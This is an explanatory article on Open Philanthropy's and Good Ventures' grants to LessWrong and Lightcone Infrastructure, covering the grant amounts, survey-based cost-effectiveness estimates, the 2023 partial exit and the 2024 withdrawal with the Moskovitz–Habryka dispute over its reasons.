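# Open Philanthropy's funding of LessWrong and Lightcone Infrastructure, and how it ended

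## The grants, from the LessWrong relaunch to the partial exit of 2023

LessWrong is a web forum about human reasoning and artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, founded it in 2009. A small team led by Oliver Habryka has run it since 2017 and took the name Lightcone Infrastructure in 2021. Between 2020 and 2023, the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy recommended $8.22 million in grants for the team. In October 2023, Open Philanthropy ended its support for Lightcone's projects other than LessWrong. In 2024, Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends, stopped accepting recommendations to fund Lightcone.

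### Why LessWrong needed rebuilding

The old forum decayed slowly. In a 2024 funding application on Manifund, a site where charitable projects raise money, Habryka traced the trouble to around 2012. That was when Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, stopped maintaining the site. By 2016, in Habryka's words, it was "basically dead". The wiki of the EA Forum has a similar history, with activity in 2015 at a fraction of its peak. (EA is effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. It overlaps heavily with LessWrong's readership.)

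Habryka thought in 2017 that nobody had combined the motivation, authority and resources needed to stop LessWrong's decline. The site ran on a modified copy of Reddit's code from 2008, and even a small change could take weeks of permissions and contracting. Anna Salamon, who ran a workshop nonprofit called the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), had made much of the case for trying to save the site. She argued that the community's writers had scattered to separate blogs and social networks, so they no longer read the same things or answered one another, and their arguments had stopped building on each other.

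Many sympathetic people expected the rescue to fail. The blogger Scott Alexander predicted in August 2017 that it would, and Nate Soares of MIRI bet Habryka that the new site would not work and did not concede until 2021. The open beta of "LessWrong 2.0" began on 20 September 2017. Habryka had done "the lion's share of the work", with help from a handful of others, according to the announcement, *LW 2.0 Open Beta starts 9/20*.

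The project was cheap at that stage. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement, had given $80,000, and Eric Rogstad, a volunteer who helped design the software, had given $10,000. Habryka did not list Open Philanthropy among the funders.

### Who recommends and who pays

Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, has staff who investigate charities and decide which ones deserve a grant. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, pays for most of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends. A single grant can therefore have two public entries. For example, Good Ventures' *LessWrong* (2020) lists $300,000 among the foundation's own awards and credits Open Philanthropy with the recommendation.

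For years this division of labour hardly mattered to charities. A commenter in *lukeprog's quick takes*, a thread on the EA Forum, explained that "OP is funding X" used to mean that Open Philanthropy had referred a grant to Good Ventures, which almost never turned one down. If Open Philanthropy's staff chose not to refer a grant, people called it a rejection and could roughly assume that most of the staff thought other grants were a better use of the money.

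That assumption fits the events of 2023 reasonably well, when the refusal came from Open Philanthropy's grantmakers, but not those of 2024, when the foundation itself decided what it would not fund.

### CFAR's grants and the question of the first money

The LessWrong team had no charitable status of its own in 2017. Its fiscal sponsor was CFAR, which Salamon and three others founded in 2012 (EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality*) to teach techniques for thinking more clearly. A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that receives and holds money for a project, so that donors can claim tax relief and the project doesn't have to set up its own accounting. CFAR had little say in the LessWrong team's work. Team members described the two as essentially separate organisations that shared a legal identity and the person who filed the taxes.

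The arrangement lasted until 2024, when Habryka set up a new charity for Lightcone. Many of the staff moved to it, while others stayed on CFAR's payroll at first and worked for the new charity under contract.

Open Philanthropy was already funding CFAR when the relaunch began, so LessWrong 2.0 may have benefited indirectly early on. Any such money could have come from three general-support grants.

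Open Philanthropy recommended the first grant to CFAR, $1,035,000 over two years, in 2016. Its staff thought CFAR's management "below the standards that we normally expect", but valued its record of steering talented people towards work on AI risk. Their published budget accounted for the whole grant and included no money for a website. It allocated $720,000 for organisational improvements, $100,000 for workshop scholarships, $120,000 for a summer programme in Europe for mathematically gifted teenagers, and $95,000 for half the cost of a new employee over two years.

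The second grant, $1,000,000 over two years, came in January 2018, four months after the open beta. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality* (2018) has no budget of this kind. The grant was general support for CFAR's work as a whole, so CFAR may have been able to spend some of it on the forum. But Open Philanthropy said it was interested in the workshops, and it planned to judge the grant mainly on whether CFAR's programmes improved people's careers. Good Ventures' *Center for Applied Rationality* (2018) describes the purpose in nearly the same words, and neither document mentions LessWrong.

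In 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended a final $375,000 "exit grant", meant to cover roughly one year of CFAR's operations. An exit grant gives a recipient time to adjust before a funder leaves.

Open Philanthropy seems unlikely to have made a separate grant to LessWrong around 2018. The EA Forum wiki put its total for LessWrong and Lightcone at $760,000 as of June 2022, exactly the sum of the two grants made in 2020 and 2021. The 2021 entry mentions the 2020 grant, but the 2020 entry mentions no earlier one. No grant is obviously missing from the CFAR records either, since the three general grants and two for a summer school come to $3.67 million, and the wiki gives a total of over $3.5 million. The wiki's totals are probably based on the funders' own databases, so they are weak independent confirmation. It is unclear whether CFAR spent any of its general support on the forum.

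Open Philanthropy therefore made its first grant clearly for LessWrong 2.0 in April 2020, two and a half years after the beta. That year, it began funding the project directly and wound down its general support for the project's sponsor, CFAR, with an exit grant. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy investigated both grants.

### The direct grants

| Date | Amount | Term | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
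| April 2020 | $300,000 | None given | General support: LessWrong.com and the team's other community websites and projects |
| May 2021 | $460,000 | None given | The same |
| September 2022 | $4,500,000 (two grants) | Two years | General support for Lightcone, including its offices and LessWrong |
| October 2023 | $2,960,000 (two grants) | Two years | $2,590,000 for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects; $370,000 as an exit grant for other work |
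| **Total** | **$8,220,000** | | |

The early grants paid for a web team. In 2020, Open Philanthropy described LessWrong as a community blog that "seeks to improve reasoning and decision-making", and Good Ventures' *LessWrong* (2021) repeats the description. The early grants also covered other sites, and the team's software came to run the EA Forum and the AI Alignment Forum, a companion to LessWrong for technical research on keeping AI systems safe.

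In *Is the influence of money pervasive even on LessWrong*, an exchange on the forum, members of the LessWrong team said that most of their funding came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grant programme financed mainly by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. They wrote that they had chosen donors partly to protect their own independence, and that they rarely discussed the site's direction with those donors.

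By September 2022 the team receiving the grants was doing much more than running LessWrong. It had renamed itself Lightcone Infrastructure in 2021 because it had begun to take on whatever the wider community seemed to lack, an approach Habryka called "end-to-end ownership". It opened the Lightcone Offices in Berkeley, a shared workplace for people and organisations working on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster), with its own operations staff and an application process. It brought about 60 students to Berkeley for two weeks to learn about AI safety, and founded a machine-learning bootcamp with the nonprofit Redwood Research. It also looked into allegations of abuse within the community and wrote the software that SFF uses to allocate grants.

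When Open Philanthropy described Lightcone's work in 2022, it put the offices ahead of the forum. The new funding was nearly six times the total it had previously given the team. Until then, Open Philanthropy had been the smallest of the three main institutional funders. By mid-2022, SFF had given over $2.3 million and the Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had given $2 million. FTX collapsed two months after the September award.

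By mid-2023, LessWrong had shrunk to a small share of Lightcone's spending. Habryka told prospective donors that Lightcone had spent about $10.5 million over the previous year, including $1.2 million on LessWrong. The budget line that included the offices, which had closed by then, came to $2.25 million, and most of the rest went to renovating a hotel that became Lighthaven, Lightcone's conference campus. A funder that cared mainly about the website had reason to question what its general support was now paying for, though Open Philanthropy never published that argument.

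### The split of October 2023

Open Philanthropy split its next award, setting aside $2,590,000 for LessWrong and "exploratory work on new projects", and $370,000 as an exit grant for Lightcone's other work. Good Ventures' *Lightcone Infrastructure* (2023) dates the award to October 2023 and lists all of it as general support.

Spread evenly over two years, the $2,590,000 award, including the exit grant, came to about $1.3 million a year. That was slightly more than the $1.2 million LessWrong had just cost, but it left very little for Lightcone's other work. Lightcone expected to need about $3 million for the coming year after counting its rental income, and the award averaged just under half of that. The exit grant was almost the same size as CFAR's 2020 exit grant, which Open Philanthropy had expected to fund a much smaller operation for about a year.

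Habryka has given the only detailed account of how this came about, in comments written after the 2024 withdrawal. According to Habryka, Lightcone submitted its request and then waited through six months of delays. Counting back from the award, the wait began in spring 2023. Habryka was still expecting to explain the organisation's plans and needs when Open Philanthropy's staff announced, "out of the blue", that they were not interested in funding any project outside LessWrong. The staff had never asked how much money Lightcone wanted for those other projects or what the projects would cost. Habryka's best guess was that the grantmakers had either never considered them or dismissed them early.

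Alexander (2023) wrote in *Open Thread 282* that Lightcone was running low on money, and blamed expensive renovations and "grants being unexpectedly thin".

One of the refused projects was Lightspeed Grants, a programme for distributing donors' money quickly. According to its launch announcement, *Launching Lightspeed Grants apply by July 6th*, individuals and nonprofits could apply, about five evaluators would judge the applications, and Tallinn was the main funder. It distributed about $8 million. Habryka had asked Open Philanthropy only for the cost of building and running the programme, not for money to give away. In a later thread, *I'm interested to know why we haven't seen Lightspeed Grants again?*, Lightcone's side put that cost at $20,000 honorariums for five evaluators plus roughly eight months of staff time.

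Habryka said the programme was meant to build something that donors besides Tallinn could use, and so to make the field less dependent on a few rich people. He attributed the decision to stop it in substantial part to the loss of Open Philanthropy's support. Two other reasons appear in the same thread: the work did not seem to pay well, and giving away millions of dollars was awkward because of a lawsuit from the FTX bankruptcy estate.

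Habryka also thought it was "not a crazy decision" to refuse and leave Lightspeed to Tallinn. He thought the greater harm came from years of hints by Open Philanthropy staff and people close to them that such work was a waste of time. Moskovitz, who had paid for the grants, replied with regret that Open Philanthropy "may have" discouraged Lightcone from seeking a wider range of funders, and he accepted a good deal of responsibility for the time the field had lost. He did not confirm Habryka's account of what the staff had said.

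Open Philanthropy's grant page lists the sums and the split but doesn't explain either. A grantmaker there who had worked on several of the Lightcone grants wrote publicly about the organisation in late 2024 and praised LessWrong, drawing partly on Open Philanthropy's surveys of people in the field. The grantmaker said they had no strong view on Lightcone's other current projects. Those comments are equally consistent with Open Philanthropy having looked only at the forum, as Habryka suspected, and with it having looked at the rest and found the case for it unproven.

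The published split qualifies Habryka's account in one respect. Open Philanthropy was willing to pay for exploratory work on new projects, so it had not confined Lightcone to running a website, although it declined to keep funding Lightcone's other existing activities.

This partial exit came eight months before Good Ventures announced, in June 2024, that it was leaving several areas of grantmaking, so the announcement cannot explain why support ended for the offices' successors or for Lightspeed. Habryka attributes the 2023 refusal to Open Philanthropy's staff, not to the preferences of Tuna and Moskovitz.

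### When the last money ran out

The October 2023 award was supposed to last until October 2025. But in late 2024 Habryka published *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* (2024), an appeal for $3 million. He wrote that Lightcone was no longer getting any money from Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures and had around $200,000 in the bank.

Neither funder's entry for the grant gives a payment date, so any explanation of the gap has to be inferred. Good Ventures does not seem to have cancelled the award, because Habryka wrote only that it would not accept *future* recommendations, and this grant was already approved. It also seems unlikely that a second instalment was still due at the time of the appeal, because the budget Habryka posted with it listed $2.55 million of expected income for the coming year, all of it from Lighthaven.

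Lightcone had most likely received the full $2,960,000 and spent it in little more than a year, as an organisation spending about $3 million a year easily could. Staff had been living on roughly half their usual salaries for six to eight months by then, so money was already short in the spring or early summer of 2024.

The grant's purpose complicates this reading. LessWrong alone would have taken about two years to spend $2,590,000. If the money was gone by late 2024, either some of it had paid for costs that the forum shared with the rest of Lightcone, or it had covered a shortfall from the months of waiting. The general support label would have allowed considerable flexibility. Lightcone's move out of CFAR in 2024 makes the money harder to trace, because the grant was made while CFAR was still the sponsor, and by the end of the following year a different charity was asking for donations.

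## What Open Philanthropy's evidence said about the value of the work

While Open Philanthropy was funding LessWrong, it twice surveyed people whose work it admired about what had helped them get into that work. About 200 people answered in 2020 and about 350 in 2023, all by invitation. LessWrong did well in both surveys, especially for its cost. Eli Rose, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, designed the 2020 survey with Claire Zabel and worked on several of the Lightcone grants. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* describes the results as one of many kinds of evidence behind grant decisions.

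### The 2020 survey

Open Philanthropy invited 242 people to take the survey and paid $200 to each of the 217 who answered. Most worked, or hoped to work, on risks from advanced AI, on preventing engineered pandemics, or on building up effective altruism and related communities. To decide whom to invite, staff asked well-connected people in each field to recommend others whose careers looked especially valuable and had come to look that way since mid-2017. As a guideline, advisers were to recommend someone if they would give up a one-off $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to keep that person in the field. Some advisers worked for organisations that the survey covered, and Open Philanthropy acknowledged that this could bias the results.

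The questionnaire took around three hours. Respondents first described, in their own words, what had most increased the good they expected to do. They then rated 34 named organisations, writings and meeting places by how much each had helped or hindered them.

Open Philanthropy turned those ratings into "impact points". "Slightly helped" earned 1 point, "helped" 3 and "helped a lot" 10, while the three grades of hindrance subtracted the same amounts. Staff and advisers also gave each respondent a weight, their guess at how much good that person's career would do. Open Philanthropy multiplied the points by this weight, so if a person with a weight of 50 said that LessWrong had "helped", the site gained 150 weighted points.

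A weighted point is a person's own report of being helped, multiplied by the funder's estimate of that person's importance. The scale is arbitrary, so the cost per point is useful only for comparing organisations. The weights were guesses, but the main results changed little when staff left out the roughly 30% of respondents with the lowest weights.

Open Philanthropy did not publish these prices in its survey report. They appear in Lightcone Infrastructure's 2024 appeal:

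| Organisation | Cost per net weighted impact point |
|---|---|
| SPARC, a summer programme for high-school students | $9 |
| LessWrong 2.0 | $46 |
| 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity | $88 |
| Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), with the EA Forum | $223 |
| CFAR | $273 |

On this measure LessWrong bought its points at about half the price that 80,000 Hours paid, and a sixth of what CFAR paid. Only SPARC did better, and volunteers ran most of it, with no charge for their time in the estimate. The comparison is also incomplete. Open Philanthropy picked organisations partly by how easily it could get their budgets, and Lightcone removed one at that organisation's request. (The missing organisation had done worse than LessWrong.)

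LessWrong's cost per unit of impact was low in large part because its budget was small. Open Philanthropy put its total impact, before any adjustment for cost, in a second tier, below 80,000 Hours, CEA and Yudkowsky's own writing, and even that ranking counted the old and new forums together.

The price table uses only impact points, one of Open Philanthropy's four measures of impact, which it recommended weighting about equally. Second-tier items scored near the top on some measures and much lower on others, so LessWrong's price might look quite different on another measure. Impact points also came from showing respondents a list of names, and prompting had large effects. Open Philanthropy itself ranked first or second when respondents saw its name and thirteenth or fifteenth when they didn't.

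Timing probably made the new site look less influential than it was. Rose thought most of the recorded impacts happened between 2015 and 2018, and LessWrong 2.0 opened only in September 2017. But the new team inherited the old forum's archive, so some respondents may have credited LessWrong 2.0 with essays published years before it opened. It is hard to tell which error is larger.

In the survey, ten of the 34 items had links to the rationalist community around LessWrong. On average, these drew negative reactions more often than the rest, though some scored very well. Reported harm made up less than 10% of the points for all but a few items.

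### Mentions per million dollars

In 2023, respondents considered a long list of named items and then chose the four that had mattered most to them. Open Philanthropy told Lightcone how many times each item was mentioned, rounded to the nearest five. Open Philanthropy had 60 mentions, Yudkowsky's writing had 45, LessWrong excluding Yudkowsky's writing had 40, and Lightcone's other work had 15.

Habryka divided the counts by rough estimates of spending to get mentions per million dollars. He left out Open Philanthropy, because he thought its score was an artefact of the survey, and Yudkowsky, because he had no budget figure for him. The last column below shows the same calculation using the same period for everyone, 3.25 years, because the survey covered 2020 to early 2023.

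| Project | Mentions | Estimated spending per year | Habryka's result | Result over 3.25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone, including LessWrong | 55 | $2.3 million | 6.8 | 7.4 |
| 80,000 Hours | 125 | $6 million | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| University groups | 90 | $5 million | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 70 | $6 million | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Habryka's results for 80,000 Hours and the conferences fit 3.25 years of spending, while his results imply about 3.5 years for Lightcone and 3.6 for university groups. Using the same period for all of them widens Lightcone's lead, so the inconsistency did not help his case.

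Lightcone's lead over 80,000 Hours would still disappear if Lightcone spent $2.64 million a year instead of $2.3 million, which is 15% more. The $2.3 million is Habryka's own rough average. It leaves out the cost of building Lighthaven, which is reasonable because the campus came too late to have helped anyone in the survey.

The result depends even more on which mentions are counted. Counting only LessWrong's 40 mentions against all of Lightcone's spending lowers it to 5.4, below both 80,000 Hours and the university groups. But that spending also covers the offices and Lightcone's other work. If LessWrong cost $1.2 million in each of those years, as it did in the year to mid-2023, the forum alone scores about 10 and the rest of Lightcone about 4. Adding Yudkowsky's 45 mentions to Lightcone's total would raise the combined result to 13, although he wrote much of the work behind those mentions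 long before Habryka's team existed.

Habryka called the exercise "an abuse of numbers" and concluded only that Lightcone was competitive with the best alternatives, a conclusion that seems fair. He stood by the reasoning a year later, when Lightcone Infrastructure's 2025 appeal repeated the estimates. But neither survey is evidence about Lighthaven.

### What the next dollar buys

Rose gave his assessment in a comment on the 2024 appeal, which Lightcone Infrastructure reprinted in 2025. He thought LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum had strongly helped bring people and knowledge into AI safety, and would probably continue to do so for some years. He found the method behind the cost estimates broadly sensible, if rough. He was not very worried that the result depended on a few people, because enough respondents had used LessWrong.

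His main reservation about the data was selection bias. Open Philanthropy surveyed people who had ended up doing work it valued, so nearly all of them had a story of being helped. It would not have invited someone who tried LessWrong, disliked the people there and gave up on AI safety. Both surveys asked about harm, but Rose doubted that the answers captured it well. This weakness affects every organisation in the tables, but it matters more for LessWrong if rationalist projects drive away more people than others do, which is at least possible given the negative reactions in 2020.

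Rose also raised the possibility that, without the site, the same discussions would have taken place somewhere else, and somewhere better. A critic in the comments on Lightcone Infrastructure's 2024 appeal went further and blamed the relaunch for killing the comment sections of independent blogs. Another commenter checked two of those blogs for the first three months of 2017, before the relaunch. On one, six of thirteen posts had no comments. The other was livelier, with up to 79 comments on a post. This small sample suggests that some independent blogs had active comment sections before the relaunch, but not all of them did.

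A donor who knew exactly how much good past work had done would still not know what an extra dollar would achieve. Rose thought returns might diminish quickly at LessWrong, because its users write most of the content for free. He guessed that they diminish 3 to 10 times more steeply than at many other grantees, and called this "a very made-up number".

Suppose a careers charity and a forum each spend $1 million a year, and the charity produces 100 units of benefit while the forum produces 200. This is roughly how 80,000 Hours and LessWrong compared in benefit per dollar in 2020. At those average rates, another $100,000 would buy 10 units from the charity and 20 from the forum.

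But organisations tend to do their most useful work first, so the next donation usually achieves less than the average one. Suppose LessWrong averages 20 units of good per $100,000 and another charity averages 10, and that the charity's next $100,000 buys 9 units, 10% below its average. The 10% is invented for illustration. If LessWrong's returns fall three times as steeply, its next $100,000 buys 14 units, which is still more than the charity's 9. If they fall ten times as steeply, it buys nothing. The two are equal at about 5.5 times, well inside Rose's range. LessWrong could therefore be twice as good as another charity on average and still be a worse place for the next donation.

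The value of a donation also depends on how much money Lightcone already had. It was nearly out of money in late 2024, so early donations helped keep the whole organisation running, and their value was closer to the value of everything it did. One donor who gave $3,000 to the appeal thought that money beyond the roughly $3 million needed to avoid a substantial downsizing was probably worth less than other opportunities.

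Rose weighed the staff's large pay cuts and his doubts about parts of Habryka's wish list, which included an AI writing assistant and AI tutors for the site, among other things. He did not try to settle the matter, but he thought many readers who shared Lightcone's goals could reasonably count it among their best options.

### Whether a cheaper LessWrong would do

In *Reasons against donating to Lightcone Infrastructure*, Mikhail Samin (2025) argued that Lightcone spends far more than LessWrong needs. He thought that running and moderating a website, or even adding features with the community's help, shouldn't take many hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, though he said he could be wrong. Samin had donated to Lightcone before and was attending a writing residency at Lighthaven when he published the post.

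Habryka replied that even a skeleton crew would cost at least $300,000 a year. A volunteer who ran the site would still be giving up at least $200,000 in income. He also said that most of Lightcone's spending went on LessWrong, which is true only after subtracting what Lighthaven earns from its guests.

LessWrong costs more than $1 million a year, mostly for the equivalent of about four staff, so something like $700,000 of that is spent on work beyond his minimum. Much of the dispute is about whether that work is necessary.

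Habryka had answered a similar doubt a year earlier, in the comments on Lightcone Infrastructure's 2024 appeal. A reader called LessWrong a clear success but was unsure that more money would improve it, and worried that new features were cluttering the site. Habryka predicted that LessWrong would die within three or four years if development slowed sharply, because that had already happened once. The old forum still had moderators, servers and someone to fix bugs, but it missed most of the shift to mobile phones, and readers gradually left. He expected AI chatbots to force a similar change, and guessed that they already referred 15–20% of new users. The reader became "significantly more optimistic" about paying for development.

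If Habryka is right, the $700,000 protects the value of the whole site, and Rose's steep curve is less of a worry. But the only evidence for this is the old forum's decline, which has several possible causes. Its writers had also scattered, as Salamon argued, and a better mobile site might not have kept them. The decline makes a bare maintenance budget look risky, but it doesn't show that the team needs to be its present size.

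### Lighthaven and its guests

The best figures on Lighthaven's value come from Lightcone's own pricing. Lightcone asked many organisations the most they would pay to hold an event there, and charged the midpoint between that amount and the extra cost of hosting the event. On average, organisers valued an event at about twice what it cost Lightcone. If an event cost $100 to host, the organiser would be willing to pay up to $200 and would be charged $150, so Habryka estimated that the venue creates about $1.33 of value for every dollar it earns. This is value to the organisers, which a donor who thinks an event is harmful would not count as a benefit.

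Samin objected that Lighthaven had hosted an event where Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke. Habryka had also told Samin that Lightcone would be willing to rent the venue to AI companies recruiting staff to work on more capable systems, perhaps at a higher price. Samin said that some friends regretted their donations when they heard this, because they had given money to a place that promised to improve humanity's long-term future.

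Habryka confirmed the policy but said that everything depended on the price. He might charge three or four times the usual rate, or more, which could cover a large part of Lightcone's running costs for months. He argued that at a high enough price the company would almost certainly lose more than it gained. But a company that agreed to pay would presumably think the event was worth the money. A better argument for the policy is that the good Lightcone could do with the fee would outweigh the harm from the recruiting, but donors who object to helping these companies at any price would not accept that either.

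Simon Lermen, another past donor at the residency, was glad that Altman had visited. He thought the safety community might be able to influence Altman a little, though he didn't particularly expect anything to come of it.

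## Good Ventures' withdrawal in 2024 and the dispute over its reasons

On 14 June 2024 Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Open Philanthropy, posted a statement from Good Ventures on the EA Forum, announcing that the foundation was leaving "a handful of sub-causes" that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, and that by default it would not enter new causes in the near term. Lightcone was one of the organisations it would no longer fund. Moskovitz and Habryka argued about the decision in the comments, and their exchange is the main public evidence of why Good Ventures made it.

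### The announcement

Good Ventures attributed the decision to its limited capacity. It had expanded quickly into many new fields, each of which took up its leaders' time and energy, and it now wanted to concentrate on fewer strategies that they felt more committed to. It was not leaving any whole programme, and the cuts came to less than 10% of any one focus area. It said the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. It expected to miss significant opportunities and hoped other donors would take some of them on.

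The affected grantees had already heard the news. Berger apologised to them for the "negative surprise" and for Open Philanthropy's part in not anticipating it. He warned that his staff would now set a higher bar for grants that might use up Good Ventures' limited attention.

In the comments, Berger confirmed that this was "a GV rather than OP decision", and that Good Ventures had not left it to Open Philanthropy to weigh the costs and benefits. A critic said that Berger's staff would no longer be able to make a non-trivial share of their most valuable grants, and that this was a huge shift. Berger agreed that the share was "non-trivial" but said that whether the shift was "huge" was a judgement call.

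Neither organisation published a list of the sub-causes. Berger named only one example, research on whether digital minds could matter morally, which Open Philanthropy's staff had been interested in exploring. Commenters added wild animal welfare, the welfare of invertebrates such as shrimp, and gene editing. Five months later Tremlett (2024), in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, was still asking affected organisations to come forward. By then the Navigation Fund had agreed to fill the funding gap at Wild Animal Initiative, a research group, through 2026.

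### How Lightcone came under the rule

Good Ventures had not publicly mentioned LessWrong or the rationality community, and it was still increasing its spending on AI safety. Berger said only that some of the exits were "on the AI side". Habryka, who had received an email about the change, described the excluded area as "rationality community building".

According to Habryka, an organisation that did any work in an area Good Ventures no longer funded generally couldn't get money for its other work either, unless the unfunded area was a very small part of what it did. He said that several members of Open Philanthropy's staff had confirmed this to him. The rule would prevent Good Ventures from funding even Lightcone's AI safety work, such as running the AI Alignment Forum. Habryka believed it also excluded SPARC, its European counterpart ESPR, and groups in the Czech Republic that worked on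 AI safety and rationality.

If Habryka was right about the rule, Lightcone's good results in Open Philanthropy's surveys could not have saved its funding. Rose wrote in late 2024 that Good Ventures withdrew before Open Philanthropy had decided whether to keep funding Lightcone, or how much to give. That fits the timing of the 2023 award, which should have lasted until October 2025, so a decision on renewal was probably not yet urgent. The withdrawal is therefore weak evidence of what the grantmakers thought of Lightcone's work. Moskovitz said he generally believed the areas he was leaving were valuable, at least in expectation.

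Habryka told Moskovitz that the policy was "more of a blacklist" than a move towards fewer priorities, because it ruled out certain methods, associations and conclusions even when people shared Good Ventures' aims. Moskovitz said this had felt like an accusation of lying, but he conceded much of Habryka's point. He said he had first tried to "take a scalpel to the problem", but his impressions of a grant when he made it were a poor guide to how it turned out, so he had concluded that "broad strokes were pragmatically needed". Habryka thanked him for clarifying and said he would not have called the original announcement a lie.

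The split award of October 2023 looks like a targeted cut, but Moskovitz didn't mention it, and Habryka blamed the grantmakers for it.

### Moskovitz's reasons

Moskovitz has since deleted his forum account (Aceso Under Glass, *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, 2025), so his comments now appear without a name. Other people's replies and quotations identify the comments described here as his.

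His first reason was the one in the announcement. He wrote that when Good Ventures was expanding, money had felt almost infinite and he had assumed that everything else was too, but that energy, attention, political influence and the ability to bear stress were all scarcer.

He gave insect welfare as an example. Funding it was a small burden, but every area he funded took some of his energy, and after long thought he was still not convinced that insects deserved money ahead of chickens, cows or pigs. His political work in the United States was a greater burden because he worried about retribution, but he believed in it enough to accept that. He had made the cuts roughly where his conviction was low and the potential for pain was high.

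One commenter asked why Open Philanthropy, if it could choose the grants on Moskovitz's behalf, couldn't carry these burdens too. Moskovitz replied, in part, that outsiders would hold him responsible anyway. Another commenter had suggested that he give a large lump sum to an independent organisation, which would then make its own choices. Moskovitz had once proposed this himself, and his team had told him it was naive to think critics would accept the excuse. Many people in San Francisco, for example, disliked him for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney, although he had not voted for Boudin. His only connection to Boudin was a 2019 grant for unrelated work to a group that backed Boudin in later years.

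The other part was that he didn't trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough to defer to it by default, because he had disagreed with the results of its grants too many times.

He also no longer wanted to wake up to find someone he loathed being given a platform, "only to discover I paid for the platform". He connected this with what rationalists call decoupling, the habit of judging an idea separately from the holder's other views. He thought decoupling had become "a kind of purity test", in which the community welcomed people with fringe opinions as long as they had at least one true, contrarian view.

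One commenter wondered whether Moskovitz meant Richard Hanania, a right-wing writer, and Manifest, a prediction-market conference, and objected that Manifest was no more a rationalist event than an effective altruist one. Moskovitz answered, without naming anyone, that rationalists were the ones who made room for such views, even in spaces that belonged to others, and that he could at least control whether he fuelled this. Habryka thought the description was unfair. He said rationalists might listen to someone on one subject despite that person's opinions on another, but were very selective about whom they came to respect.

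Finally, Moskovitz wanted the field to have more funders, who would share the cost and the work of making and defending decisions. Habryka wanted this too, but they disagreed about how to achieve it. Moskovitz hoped other donors would join Open Philanthropy and make it less dependent on him, and he offered to leave its board. Habryka thought a new donor giving more than about $200 million should probably set up a separate organisation and hire some of Open Philanthropy's staff, who would otherwise still consider Moskovitz's reputation and preferences when advising the newcomer. Habryka has since worked on a different approach, a better version of the software that SFF uses to allocate grants, which he discussed with Chen in *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*.

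### Whether it was about public relations

The most common summary of all this is that Moskovitz was protecting his reputation. He seemed to accept it at first, then rejected it.

Habryka had guessed that "limited capacity" was a euphemism. He suspected that Tuna and Moskovitz had strong opinions about work that could hurt their public reputation, or that was "weird" in a way that might cause them more problems. Moskovitz replied that this was "basically right", and added that the problems affected effective altruism as a whole too. Research on digital minds, for instance, might lead people to think that worries about AI depended on machines becoming conscious, as in the *Terminator* films.

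Readers took this as an admission that the cuts were about public relations. Moskovitz withdrew the statement, explaining that he had read everything after the "or" as going beyond reputation. He called "PR risk" an "unnecessarily narrow mental frame" and asked people to quote rather than paraphrase him. Habryka said he too had meant more than public relations.

The argument resumed a year later in the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*. One commenter collected Moskovitz's objections and argued that the usual summary left out important detail, mostly in a way that made him look bad. Habryka replied that Moskovitz had complained about particular misreadings while "confirming the broad strokes". The commenter agreed that reputation was part of the calculation but listed other likely motives. Moskovitz might feel morally responsible for keeping his money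 away from bad projects, and he might find it draining to answer for work he had no time to examine.

Reputation seems to have been one of Moskovitz's main concerns, but it can't account for everything he said. If nobody could ever find out who had paid for a grant, the trouble over Boudin and any embarrassment about digital minds would disappear. But Moskovitz would still know that he had paid for a platform for someone he loathed, and he would still be unconvinced about insects.

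### What Habryka wanted instead

Habryka asked Moskovitz to judge Lightcone by its effect on the risk from AI, a priority they shared, and said Moskovitz could evaluate the work himself or leave that to Open Philanthropy. Habryka argued that Moskovitz did not need to like the rationality community to fund it, and that if Moskovitz was right about the community's faults, they would show up as a lack of impact.

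Habryka also thought the policy would do harm well beyond Lightcone. He argued that AI research requires people to follow arguments to conclusions that may hurt them socially, so a funder who penalises strange conclusions will drive away some of the most capable and honest people. He thought the policy would drive away donors too, and credited unusual projects, including LessWrong, MIRI and work on wild animal suffering, with helping to attract Tallinn and two cryptocurrency entrepreneurs, Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb.

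Moskovitz found it counterintuitive that these donors would have stayed away without Open Philanthropy's grants. He thought effective altruism had become less attractive to other funders as it expanded, and that a different approach might have built a much larger coalition.

Both men could be partly right, since the same strange ideas could attract a few committed donors and put off a larger number of cautious ones, but neither offered figures. Wild Animal Initiative's rescue by the Navigation Fund, which McCaleb is behind, is some evidence for Habryka, but it is also what Good Ventures had hoped would happen. Another commenter noted that most of the recent bad press about effective altruism concerned work that Good Ventures was still funding. Moskovitz accepted that plenty of negative attention would continue, and said he came from the "less is less" school of public relations.

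Evidence could in principle settle that part of the argument, but not the question of what a donor is answerable for. Habryka noted that billionaires buy yachts without having to defend them, and thought Moskovitz could likewise give money to good projects without defending everything they did. As a forum operator, he thought his job was to let readers form their own opinions of the people on LessWrong, even though he had found many of them "despicable". He also thought that refusing to fund something has consequences. In his view, a donor who pays for AI safety to grow quickly, but not for the places where people in the field argue and learn, is like a manager who hires too many people and neglects to train them.

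Moskovitz thought he could not escape responsibility for his grantees, "reputationally or otherwise". He would rather give up some potential good than stay responsible for the rationality community, even if funding it seemed worthwhile on balance. So even if Habryka had won every argument about Lightcone's impact, the decision might not have changed. Moskovitz said he had long accepted that he would not live up to Habryka's values and was "only trying to get back into integrity with [his] own".

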